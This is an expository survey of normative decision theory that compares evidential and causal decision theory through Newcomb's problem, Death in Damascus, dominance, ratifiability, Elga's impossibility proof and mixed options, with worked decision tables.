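# Formal adequacy conditions for decision theories and the results showing they conflict

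## Decision problems, two rival theories and what an adequacy condition is

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Economists and psychologists also use it to predict what people do, but philosophers mostly treat it as normative, that is, as an account of what makes a choice rational. A decision theory in this sense is a rule that takes a description of the agent's situation and picks out the options she may rationally choose. Philosophers compare competing rules partly by their results in particular puzzle cases and partly by general conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. Some of these conditions are very hard to deny individually, but they cannot all be true together.

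### Decision tables

A decision problem has options the agent can choose and states the world may be in. An option and a state together determine an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, and the numbers in the table measure how much she values each outcome.

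| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes' values, with each value weighted by its probability. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The recommendation depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order. Suppose she values being dry but encumbered at 4, wet at 2, and dry with free hands at 8. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so she should leave it.

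She can choose rationally without doing any of this arithmetic. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes using a theory to guide deliberation from using it as a standard for judging a choice, which is the use that matters here. A rule can be a good standard even if it is a poor guide.

In what follows, each column of a decision table stands for a state, which is a way the world may be that the agent's choice does not causally affect, such as the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as states when studying affects whether he passes.

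### Newcomb's problem

The two main theories differ over choices that are evidence about a state but do not affect it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

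Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a smaller version with easier numbers. The agent must take exactly one of two boxes, L ("less") and M ("more"). If the predictor expected her to take L, he put $100 in L and $110 in M. If he expected her to take M, he left L empty and put $10 in M. His predictions are 90% reliable whichever box she takes, and her choice cannot change the contents. A dollar counts as one unit of value.

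| | He predicted L | He predicted M |
|---|---|---|
| Take L | 100 | 0 |
| Take M | 110 | 10 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the option. Write V(X, K) for the value of choosing option X in state K, and P(K | X) for the probability of K given that the agent chooses X. Then the quantity to maximise is

D(X) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K | X) × V(X, K).

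Gallow says that D(X) measures how glad the agent would be to learn that she had chosen X. If she takes L, the predictor probably foresaw it, so D(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If she takes M, he probably foresaw that, so D(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. According to EDT, she should take L.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of each state as it stands, without conditioning on the option:

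U(X) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K) × V(X, K).

Let p be her probability that he predicted L. Then U(L) = 100p, while U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. U(M) is 10 higher than U(L) whatever p is, because M holds $10 more than L in both columns. According to CDT, she should therefore take M. CDT has several formulations, some of which use conditionals of the form "if I were to choose X, such-and-such would happen", but they agree in cases like this one.

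The two formulas give the same answer in most everyday decisions, but not in Newcomb's problem. For example, carrying an umbrella gives the walker no evidence about the weather, so P(K | X) equals P(K), and D(X) equals U(X) for every option.

Defenders of L point out that people who take L leave with $90 on average, while people who take M leave with $20. Causalists answer that the game is set up to reward irrationality, and that everyone who took L passed up a box with $10 more in it. They also have an example without a predictor, which comes from Nozick and is retold in Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who had a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The genes for the disease also incline people to academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but notices that becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is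 his father. Nozick thought, plausibly, that it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe's career has no influence on who his father was. It remains open whether the boxes are really like Joe's case, and Schmidtz and Wright would take the single box in the million-dollar version if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction.

Nozick reported that people "divide almost evenly" on the problem and that many on each side think the other side is being silly. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. A few philosophers dispute which answer each theory gives. Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, favours taking both boxes, and Wolfgang Spohn argued that CDT favours taking one. This report follows the usual view that EDT favours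 L and CDT favours M.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem the agent's opinion about what she is going to do drops out of the causal calculation, because p cancels. Often it does not cancel. To keep track of it, causalists use a third quantity, the value of X by the lights of someone who has just learned that she chooses Y and has learned nothing else:

U_Y(X) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K | Y) × V(X, K).

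For Gallow's two boxes the results are these.

| | Value of L | Value of M |
|---|---|---|
| On learning that she takes L | 90 | 100 |
| On learning that she takes M | 10 | 20 |

In the table, evidentialists compare 90 with 20, the value of each option given the news that she chooses that option. This value, D(X), is the same as U_X(X). Causalists compare the numbers within each row, and M has the higher number in both rows.

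*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) adapts an old tale into *Death in Damascus*, a case in which no option gives the better outcome in both possible states. In the tale, a man meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death is coming for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him all along. In the philosophical version, the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book lists the city he chooses.

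Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, sets out the symmetric form, with survival worth 1,000 and death worth 0.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Be in Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 |
| Be in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |

Suppose again that the predictions are 90% reliable. By EDT the options tie, since each gives a 10% chance of survival and so scores 100. That seems right. For CDT we need the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo, which depends on her probability, a, that she will be there herself. Her probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a, so U(Aleppo) = 900 − 800a and U(Damascus) = 100 + 800a.

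| Her probability of choosing Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 660 | 340 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | Either |
| 0.7 | 340 | 660 | Damascus |

CDT's verdict therefore depends on her beliefs about her own choice, and it shifts towards the other city as she grows more confident of where she will go. If she heads for Aleppo because CDT favours it, she becomes more confident that she will be in Aleppo, and at some point CDT favours Damascus. Once she is sure of Aleppo, going there has a value of 100 and going to Damascus has a value of 900. These values are reversed if she is sure of Damascus. Neither option is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best on the supposition that she has chosen it.

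Podgorski objects that the options ought to tie, and that the agent's forecast of her own behaviour is a strange basis for a decision. A lazy man who expects to stay in Aleppo should not count his laziness as a reason to ride to Damascus, when he can falsify the forecast just by deciding to go. Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone can hold probabilities about her own options while she is still deliberating. If they are right, CDT has no probabilities to use in this case. James Joyce, who defends CDT, thinks a deliberating agent can hold them. In the version of the theory that he and Frank Arntzenius favour, she keeps revising them until they settle, here at one half.

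### Conditions and verdicts

The dispute about the boxes can't be settled with the two formulas, because an evidentialist can cite D, a causalist can cite U, and each rejects the other's quantity. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells conclude that progress requires an argument that doesn't appeal to any expected value. The usual candidate is an argument from dominance. Option X dominates option Y if X does better than Y in every state, and the proposed requirement is that a rational agent never chooses a dominated option. M dominates L, so this requirement rules out L without using any probabilities.

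An adequacy condition is a general requirement that any acceptable decision theory is supposed to meet in every decision problem of a stated class. One example is "Never choose a dominated option." Formally, we can treat a decision theory as a function that assigns a set of permissible options to each decision problem, and an adequacy condition as a restriction on those sets. A single problem where the theory's set breaks the restriction shows that the theory violates the condition, which is why the literature contains so many small, unusual games. Showing that a theory meets a condition takes a proof that covers the whole class.

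A verdict on a single case is much weaker than a general condition such as Dominance. "Take M in Gallow's game" fits CDT, but it also fits the rule of always taking the box whose letter comes later in the alphabet. Dominance applies even to games nobody has invented yet, and the reason for it is that the dominated option is worse whatever state the world is in.

Philosophers disagree about how far verdicts about cases should count against conditions. One common method is reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces to John Rawls. One starts from considered judgments about cases, looks for general principles that accommodate them, and revises either side where they clash. An online essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards*, rejects this method. To judge that one should choose A is just to claim that the reasons favour A, so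 the judgment can't be a further reason for A. On this view, intuitions about cases only help us find reasons. Spencer and Wells, by contrast, reject dominance because of cases in which a dominated option strikes them as plainly right. But they also explain why the condition fails in those cases, as the essay requires. The two approaches are therefore closer in practice than they look. A counterexample counts against a condition, and it counts much more if it comes with an explanation of why the condition fails.

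### What a test has to compare

The conditions differ in how much one has to examine to find a violation. A single decision table is enough for some, including dominance and the requirements that the agent choose a ratifiable option and avoid choices she can foresee regretting.

Other conditions compare two menus. The best known, which sounds like a plain consistency requirement, is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if an agent is not permitted to choose an option from a smaller menu, she is not permitted to choose it from a larger menu that contains the smaller one. When predictors are involved, however, it is not obvious when a smaller decision counts as part of a larger one. Gallow thinks that much depends on this, including whether CDT violates IIA at all.

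Some adequacy conditions concern a series of choices made over time. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep following the plan she judged best at the start. A related condition is that she should not fall for a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off than another series open to her. Someone who expects her desires to change may sensibly act now to limit what she can do later, so these conditions apply only where her values stay the same and she learns nothing unforeseen. Even then, some causalists refuse to judge a series as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that an agent controls only the choice in front of her, and that a series is rational if each choice in it is. Gallow's complaint that an evidentialist would give up $60 to avoid learning what the boxes hold raises the same issue, because it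 involves two choices, whether to look and which box to take.

Finally, one can apply a decision theory to the choice of which decision theory to follow. The theory is self-recommending if it selects itself. CDT has some difficulty meeting this condition, because a causalist who could shape her own character before the prediction would have reason to become someone who takes one box. Causalists can admit this and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational choice once their contents are fixed.

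### Impossibility results

An impossibility result is a proof that no decision theory meets every condition on some list throughout a stated class of problems. Newcomb's problem already yields a small one. Consider these requirements:

1. The agent never chooses a dominated option.
2. The agent never chooses an option when another has a higher D.
3. Every decision problem has at least one permissible option.

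In Gallow's game, dominance rules out L, since M pays $10 more in both states. The requirement to maximise D rules out M, since 20 is less than 90. That leaves no permissible option, so no theory can meet all three requirements in every problem. Evidentialists give up dominance, and causalists give up the requirement to maximise D. A third response is to keep both and accept that the game is a rational dilemma, a decision problem in which every option is impermissible. The proof gives no reason to prefer any one of these responses.

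Whether the requirements conflict depends on the class of problems as much as on the list of requirements. If we consider only problems like the walker's, in which the agent's choice is no evidence about the state, then D and U are equal for every option, and a dominated option always has a lower D than the option that dominates it. All three requirements then hold together if the agent may choose any option that maximises D. The proof is therefore no objection to someone who thinks that decision theory need only cover problems of that sort.

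This small result will not trouble a causalist, who never accepted the second requirement. A result has more force when people on both sides find its conditions appealing. Briggs (2010) argues for such a result in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*. EDT, CDT and benchmark theory, which scores each option by how far it beats a standard, all face counterexamples, and Briggs's explanation is that no decision rule can do everything we want. Briggs adds that all plausible rules agree in most decision situations, so the conflict is confined to unusual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two 2024 papers on the instability in Death in Damascus. Gallow argues that a theory which removes the instability must also reject a form of dominance, and Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argue that the proposed ways of removing it are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in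 Newcomb's problem.

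## Dominance

The ban on dominated options looks like the safest of the three requirements that conflict in Gallow's game, because it needs no probabilities. However, applying it requires dividing up the possibilities, and most of its problems arise from that step.

### Strict, weak and causal dominance

Dominance is defined relative to a list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. One option strictly dominates another if it has the better outcome under every possibility. It weakly dominates the other if its outcome is at least as good under every possibility and better under at least one that the agent thinks has some chance of being true.

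M strictly dominates L in Gallow's game. If the predictor instead put $100 in each box when he predicted L, M and L would tie in that case, and M would only weakly dominate L. U(M) would then exceed U(L) by 10(1 − p), where p is the probability that he predicted L. M would therefore still have the higher causal expected value unless the agent was certain that he predicted L.

These definitions are too broad because they allow any columns. The student's earlier argument that studying is pointless whether she passes or fails illustrates the problem. Suppose passing is worth 10 to her, failing is worth 0, and studying reduces either value by 1.

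| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 1 in both columns. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, its expected value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, against 3 for not studying. Spencer and Wells explain the mistake using what they call an option's actual value, the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Dominance reasoning is supposed to show that one option has more actual value than another, but it fails to do so when choosing differently would have put the agent in a different column. In their own example, an extortionist will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Refusing leaves her $10 better off whether the windshield ends up intact or broken, but she should obviously pay, since a new one costs $1,000.

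Causalists therefore allow only columns that the choice does not causally affect, which is to say states. The student's problem then needs three.

| | Would pass either way (0.3) | Would pass only if she studies (0.6) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The expected values are still 8 and 3, but neither option now dominates the other. Causal dominance is dominance across states when the agent knows she has no influence over which state is true. CDT can never recommend a causally dominated option, because it weights both options' values in each state by the same probability, and the dominating option has the larger value in every state.

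### The argument for taking M

Applied to Gallow's game, the argument runs as follows.

1. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and the agent knows that her choice cannot affect what he predicted.
2. Whichever option he predicted, M holds $10 more than L.
3. Therefore M causally dominates L.
4. A rational agent never chooses a causally dominated option.
5. Therefore she must take M.

The description of the game guarantees premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 follows from them by definition, so an opponent has to reject premise 4. One argument for premise 4 goes back to Nozick, and Kment retells it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. If the agent could look inside the boxes, she would take M whatever she saw. It seems perverse for her to choose L when she already knows that a better-informed version of herself would not.

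Evidentialists agree that the student reasons badly, but they explain her mistake differently. They hold that dominance reasoning is safe only when each column is equally probable whichever option the agent takes, and passing is much more probable given that she studies than given that she doesn't. Gallow's game also fails this condition, since the probability that he predicted L is 0.9 if she takes L and 0.1 if she takes M. Both restrictions give the right answer about the student and the extortionist, so we can't use those cases to decide between them. Evidentialists can also grant that anyone who saw the contents would take M, because looking would remove the connection between her choice and the prize.

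David Papineau thinks the evidentialist rule needs no defence, because everyone wants the results they desire to be probable. The causalist can reply by appealing to the options' actual value. A student who skips studying may well end up worse off than if she had studied, whereas the agent in Gallow's game is certain that box M contains more money than box L, so she would knowingly take less money by choosing L.

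Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour tried to reach M without premise 4. Their proposal, which Stern examines in *The Chances of Choices*, keeps the evidentialist's formula but treats a genuine choice as an intervention, something that sets the agent's behaviour independently of its usual causes. An intervention would give no evidence about the prediction, so D would favour M. But the predictor's record gives the agent every reason to think that she is not intervening. Meek and Glymour's defenders can reply that rationality governs only genuine choices, and that she should choose as if she were making one. The dispute is then over what counts as a choice, and it becomes pressing if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do.

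### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a case in which the laws of nature take the place of the predictor. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, meaning that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws, determines everything she does. She also thinks she chooses freely. She can raise her hand or lower it, and each is a bet on a proposition P: the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

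| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her hand is $9 better for Suzie than lowering it, whether P is true or false. She can't affect the distant past or the laws, so raising causally dominates lowering. If p is her probability for P, U(raise) is 11p − 1 and U(lower) is 11p − 10. But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore requires her to take a bet she is certain to lose when she could take one she is certain to win.

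A causalist might want to delete the two impossible cells, in which Suzie raises her hand with P true or lowers it with P false. That would leave −$1 for raising and $1 for lowering, so lowering would win. Ahmed replies that CDT itself requires those cells, because it evaluates raising her hand by what would happen if she raised it. On David Lewis's standard account, the closest possibility in which someone acts differently has the same past and a small violation of the actual laws. Suppose Suzie is in fact going to lower her hand. Then P is true, and it would still have been true if she had raised her hand, so she would have won $10. CDT gives weight to that $10 even though she could collect it only if the laws of nature were broken.

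The certain loss is less important than it sounds. If we add $10 to every payoff, raising her hand gets her $9 for certain and lowering it gets her $11, so nobody loses money, and the dominance argument is unchanged. The case then has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where many causalists would still take both boxes. The two cases seem to differ in how people react to them. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried this one on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred lowering the hand, and that the causalists among them insisted that CDT must somehow agree. The poll was informal, but it suggests that causalists trust premise 4 less here than in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed adds that sensible people believe in determinism, while only a "space cadet" would believe in an infallible predictor.

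He also has a version for someone who thinks the laws are partly random. Let Q be a fact about the distant past, and suppose the laws make Q 80% likely to be true if she lowers her hand and 80% likely to be false if she raises it. Raising her hand pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if Q is false, while lowering it pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if Q is false. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, yet those who raise lose 20 cents on average and those who lower gain 20 cents. This version is less persuasive because it is in effect Newcomb's problem with an 80% reliable predictor, and a causalist who takes both boxes there has little reason to change her mind.

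### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a very large family can both handle bets about the laws and take both boxes. He calls these theories suppositional. They value an option at its expected value under the probabilities the agent gets by supposing that she chooses it. EDT and the best-known versions of CDT are all suppositional, and differ only in how supposing changes the probabilities. A causalist who wants an improved version of CDT that does both would therefore have to look outside this family.

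In "Betting on the laws", an agent cares only about speaking the truth. She considers N, a deterministic theory such as Newtonian mechanics, more likely true than false. Raising her hand affirms N, and keeping it down denies N. She assigns a value of 1 to saying something true and 0 to saying something false, so surely she should raise her hand.

In "Newcomb on the past" her options and beliefs are the same, but what she cares about is different. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with N, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large amount m if H is true and a small amount t if she keeps her hand down.

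| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | m | 0 |
| Keep it down | m + t | t |

She has no influence over the world in 1900, so keeping her hand down causally dominates raising it, and a causalist should say that she must keep it down.

The next table gives the probabilities of the four combinations of H and N on each supposition. Two cells are zero because they describe impossible cases. If N is true and she raises her hand, the world in 1900 must have been in a state that made her do it, so H is true. If H and N are both true, she raises her hand.

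| | H and N | H, not N | N, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises it | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first problem, raising wins if N is true, which has probability a, and keeping the hand down wins if N is false, which has probability d + f. The verdict that she should raise it requires

a > d + f.

In the second problem, raising is worth m(a + b) and keeping the hand down is worth md + t. The verdict that she should keep it down requires a + b − d < t/m. This must hold however small t is compared with m, so

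a + b ≤ d.

Since probabilities are never negative, a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a. This is a contradiction, so no suppositional theory gives both verdicts.

For example, suppose that N has probability 0.9 and that the agent tries to hold the probabilities of N and H fixed whichever act she supposes, since she can influence neither. If she supposes that she raises her hand, N can be true only if H is, so H must have probability at least 0.9. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H can be true only if N is false, so H can have probability at most 0.1. No single probability for H meets both requirements. Elga proves that this conflict arises whenever N is more likely true than false.

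He does not say which assumption to reject. Evidentialists reject the second verdict. Benchmark theory gives both verdicts, and the proof does not apply to it because it is not suppositional. However, it sometimes requires choosing a dominated option.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the algebra but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. The agent begins with the same beliefs in each. But the prizes differ, and learning about them can change her opinion about what she will do, as in Death in Damascus, and therefore her opinion about the laws and the past. She can become confident in the first problem that she will raise her hand, and so that H is true, but in the second that she will keep it down, and so that H is false. She then has different probabilities in the two problems when she acts, and the proof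 only rules out getting both verdicts from the same set of probabilities.

Fusco illustrates this with two games about whether to stay in Hoboken, New Jersey, or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has already placed the money.

| | Predicted Hoboken | Predicted Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| First game: stay | $10 | $0 |
| First game: go | $0 | $15 |
| Second game: stay | $20 | $0 |
| Second game: go | $25 | $5 |

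Suppose the agent starts 75% confident that the prediction was Hoboken. In the first game, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so she leans towards staying and becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it. In the second game, going is worth $20 and staying is worth $15, so she leans towards going and becomes more confident of the opposite prediction.

One might object that she could face both of Elga's problems at once, and she can't have two sets of beliefs. Fusco answers that the payoffs then add up to a new problem. If keeping her hand down is worth t and correctly affirming or denying N is worth k, keeping it down dominates only when t is greater than k. With $1,000 for keeping it down and $2,000 for being right about N, a causalist may raise it.

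The answer about combined bets seems right to me merely as a point about payoffs, but the main reply is less convincing. In New Jersey, the starting probability of 0.75 supports both choices, whereas no single set of probabilities supports both of Elga's verdicts. Elga's result about holding N and H fixed also applies to any probabilities that make N more likely than not, including those the agent has after deliberating. In the first problem, once she is nearly sure she will raise her hand, supposing that she keeps it down has to allow for a different past. In the second, once she is nearly sure she will keep it down, supposing that she raises it has to make N improbable. Fusco denies that a causalist must settle whether the past or the laws would have been different before deciding what to do. But the two verdicts require different answers to that question, and the reply includes no explanation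 of why the answer should change with the prizes.

### If the past or the laws depend on the choice

A causalist can keep premise 4 and deny that P and H describe states. Cian Dorr argues that if someone had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. On this view, raising Suzie's hand no longer dominates in Betting on the Past, because P would have been false if she had raised it. The differences in the past might be microscopic, so the predictor's record could stay fixed and the argument for M could still hold.

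Kment shows that a small change to the bet recreates the problem. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, together with the world's actual state yesterday, necessitate that she doesn't raise her hand. With the same payoffs and the laws held fixed, raising her hand dominates again, though it is still certain to lose. Letting the laws vary instead of the past gives the right answer for this bet but the wrong one for the original.

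One could also say that Suzie does influence the distant past. Some philosophers analyse causes as means of control, and on that analysis her choice may count as a cause of P. According to CDT, she should then lower her hand. Ahmed accepts that his argument fails if this is right, but it would also mean that, under determinism, everything anyone does affects the remote past. The argument for M might then fail too, since premise 1 is that the agent cannot affect an earlier prediction.

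Other causalists leave certain possibilities out of the calculation. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) ignore an outcome when the agent is certain that reaching it by the option in question would break the laws. That removes Suzie's $10 prize. Kment objects with a case involving a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads yesterday. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Both options can now win without breaking any law, so the rule excludes no outcomes and recommends raising. But raising guarantees that P is false, so it wins only 40% of the time, while lowering wins 60% of the time.

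James Joyce suggests that if determinism holds, the agent has no real decision to make, so she should consider only the possibilities in which determinism is false. Kment imagines someone almost certain of determinism who can bet on it or against it. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to imply that this person should bet against determinism to win $1, which is hard to believe.

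Kment would restrict dominance instead. It would apply to two options only if, for each option, assuming that the facts beyond the agent's influence leave it open does not change her probabilities for the states. An agent who is certain that nothing settles her choice in advance always meets this condition. If she is certain that something does settle it, an option is open exactly when she takes it, and the condition becomes the evidentialist's.

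This rule gives the expected answers about both of Ahmed's bets, but it makes Newcomb's problem depend on the agent's views about determinism. In the million-dollar version with a 99% reliable predictor, suppose the agent thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that her choice is undetermined, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000, even if the past makes one choice 99.99% likely. If she is certain that her choice is determined, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. Kment accepts this jump because the probabilities the rule uses also jump. This explains the jump, but a causalist who never thought determinism mattered to Newcomb's problem will probably see it as a reason to reject the rule. The causalist then still has to explain why she may hold the prediction fixed when Suzie may not hold P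 fixed.

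## Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, wanted his theory to recommend M without relying on facts about what the agent can causally influence. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he therefore added the condition that a rational agent makes only ratifiable decisions. The condition did not quite achieve his aim, but causalists adopted it for their own reasons.

### Jeffrey's condition

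Jeffrey distinguishes deciding on an option from carrying it out. Suppose the agent has finally decided on X but has not yet acted. Her decision is evidence about the state, so she can work out what each option is worth given the beliefs she now has. Her decision is ratifiable if X still comes out best. Jeffrey put this informally, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives the precise version. X is ratifiable if and only if

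U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y) for every option Y.

In Gallow's game, M is worth 10 more than L whichever option the agent has decided on, so M is ratifiable and L is not. Jeffrey could therefore keep the evidential formula, limit it to ratifiable decisions, and recommend M.

This works only if carrying out the decision tells the agent nothing more about the state. Jeffrey himself reported a problem case from Bas van Fraassen, in which an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a player might fail to carry out her decision, and her clone tends to fail in the same way, then her act is still evidence about the clone's act after she has decided. Cooperating can then pass Jeffrey's informal test even though defecting dominates it. Skyrms's formula avoids this because it values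 every option using the same probabilities for the states. But applying it requires a causal judgment about which facts are states, and someone willing to make that judgment can simply maximise U.

The condition appeals to causalists because an agent who settles on an unratifiable option thinks, as she does so, that some other option is better. Once she is certain that she will choose X, her probabilities are the ones she has on learning that she chooses X, so U(Y) equals U_X(Y) for every option Y. Skyrms proves that if an option stays ratifiable up to the moment she becomes certain of choosing it, it maximises U at that moment. This holds even if her view of the predictor changes along the way, provided that it changes continuously.

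A problem can have several ratifiable options. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, a perfect predictor rewards the agent for doing what he foresaw, with 1 unit for the first option and 2 for the second. Each option is best on the supposition that she chooses it, so both are ratifiable. If she starts out 90% confident that he foresaw the first, U is higher for the first option (0.9 against 0.2), while D is higher for the second (2 against 1). A complete theory therefore needs a further rule to choose between ratifiable options.

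### When no option passes

In Death in Damascus, by contrast, neither city is ratifiable, and Death need not be 90% reliable for this to hold. Let r be the probability that he predicted correctly, and suppose only that r is greater than one half. On the supposition that the agent goes to Aleppo, being there is worth 1,000(1 − r) and being in Damascus is worth 1,000r, which is more. The same holds with the cities exchanged. So these two requirements conflict:

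1. An option is permissible only if it is ratifiable.
2. Every decision problem has at least one permissible option.

Causalists could dismiss the earlier conflict in Gallow's game because one of its three requirements was to maximise D. This conflict is harder for them to dismiss because its first requirement is only that the agent not do something she will think inferior as she does it.

Suppose an agent is about to receive some information, or just to think for a while, and she knows that she will then maximise U and how she will break any tie. Skyrms shows that she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable option. Each piece of information that would lead her to choose X makes X best. X is therefore also best given only that she received one of those pieces of information, which amounts to learning that she chooses X. Death in Damascus has no ratifiable option, so nobody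 facing Death can have this knowledge of herself. An agent who doesn't know how she would break a tie can still know that she will maximise U, but only if her probabilities make the two cities exactly equal in value.

### Mixed options

William Harper, who defended the first requirement in the 1980s, kept the second in most cases by adding options. The man in Damascus could toss a fair coin and go to Aleppo on heads. If Death can't foresee how the coin lands, the toss has an expected value of 500, and so does choosing either city, on the supposition that he tosses. No option has a higher expected value than tossing, so tossing is ratifiable. He also has no reason to change his mind after the coin lands heads, because heads is no evidence of where Death is.

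Options like this, which leave the choice to a chance device, are mixed options. To see why one of them is ratifiable, let m be the chance that the device sends the agent to Aleppo, and let f(m) be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she uses that device. If f(m) is below one half, she would do better to go to Aleppo outright, and if it is above one half, she would do better to go to Damascus outright. If it is exactly one half, every device is equally good, so the one she chose is ratifiable. If Death is 90% reliable, f(0) is 0.1 and f(1) is 0.9, so if f is continuous, it must equal one half for some m between 0 and 1.

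The general proof works the same way for any finite list of options, provided every mixture of them is also available. It assigns to each mixture the set of mixtures with the highest value given the beliefs the agent would have on choosing it. This set is never empty, and it includes every blend of its members. If the probabilities of the states vary continuously with the mixture, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some mixture belongs to its own set and is therefore ratifiable. Game theorists use the same argument to show that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own.

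The proof assumes that the agent can choose any mixture without penalty and that the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly. Suppose instead that Death goes to whichever city the agent makes more likely, and to Aleppo if she makes them equally likely. If she tosses a fair coin, he is certain to be in Aleppo, so going straight to Damascus would be better. Every other mixture fails too. Skyrms mentions other ways the repair could fail. A hostile predictor might foresee how the coin lands, for instance, or randomising might carry such a large penalty that any pure option is preferable.

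The agent may also have no coin. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* argues that an agent's real options are states of mind, including indecision between two acts, so something close to a mixed option is always available. But this does not help if someone punishes indecision, as the post concedes. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that Death predicts with only 60% reliability, while his sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. Going to either city gives a 40% chance of survival, and staying undecided gives none. The agent should surely pick a city, yet neither city is ratifiable. Harper thought such cases pathological and accepted that the theory makes no recommendation in them. His position restricts the second requirement to problems in which suitable mixtures exist.

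### Paying for the coin

Even a small fee for randomising makes a large difference. In Dicing with Death (Ahmed 2014), which *Tournament Decision Theory* retells, Death is practically infallible but can't foresee the toss of one particular coin. The agent can pay a fee of 1 to choose her city by tossing that coin.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
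| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 499 on average | 499 on average |

D is 499 for the toss and 0 for either city. But whatever the agent believes about where Death is, the causal values of the two cities add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is worth 500 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the toss. The toss also isn't ratifiable, because if she supposes that she buys it, one of the cities is still worth at least 500. The free coin supplied a ratifiable option, but with a fee of 1 there is none. Yet Ahmed's reason for tossing is just as good as before, namely that in a high-stakes game of hide-and-seek, one does better against someone who can't predict the hiding place.

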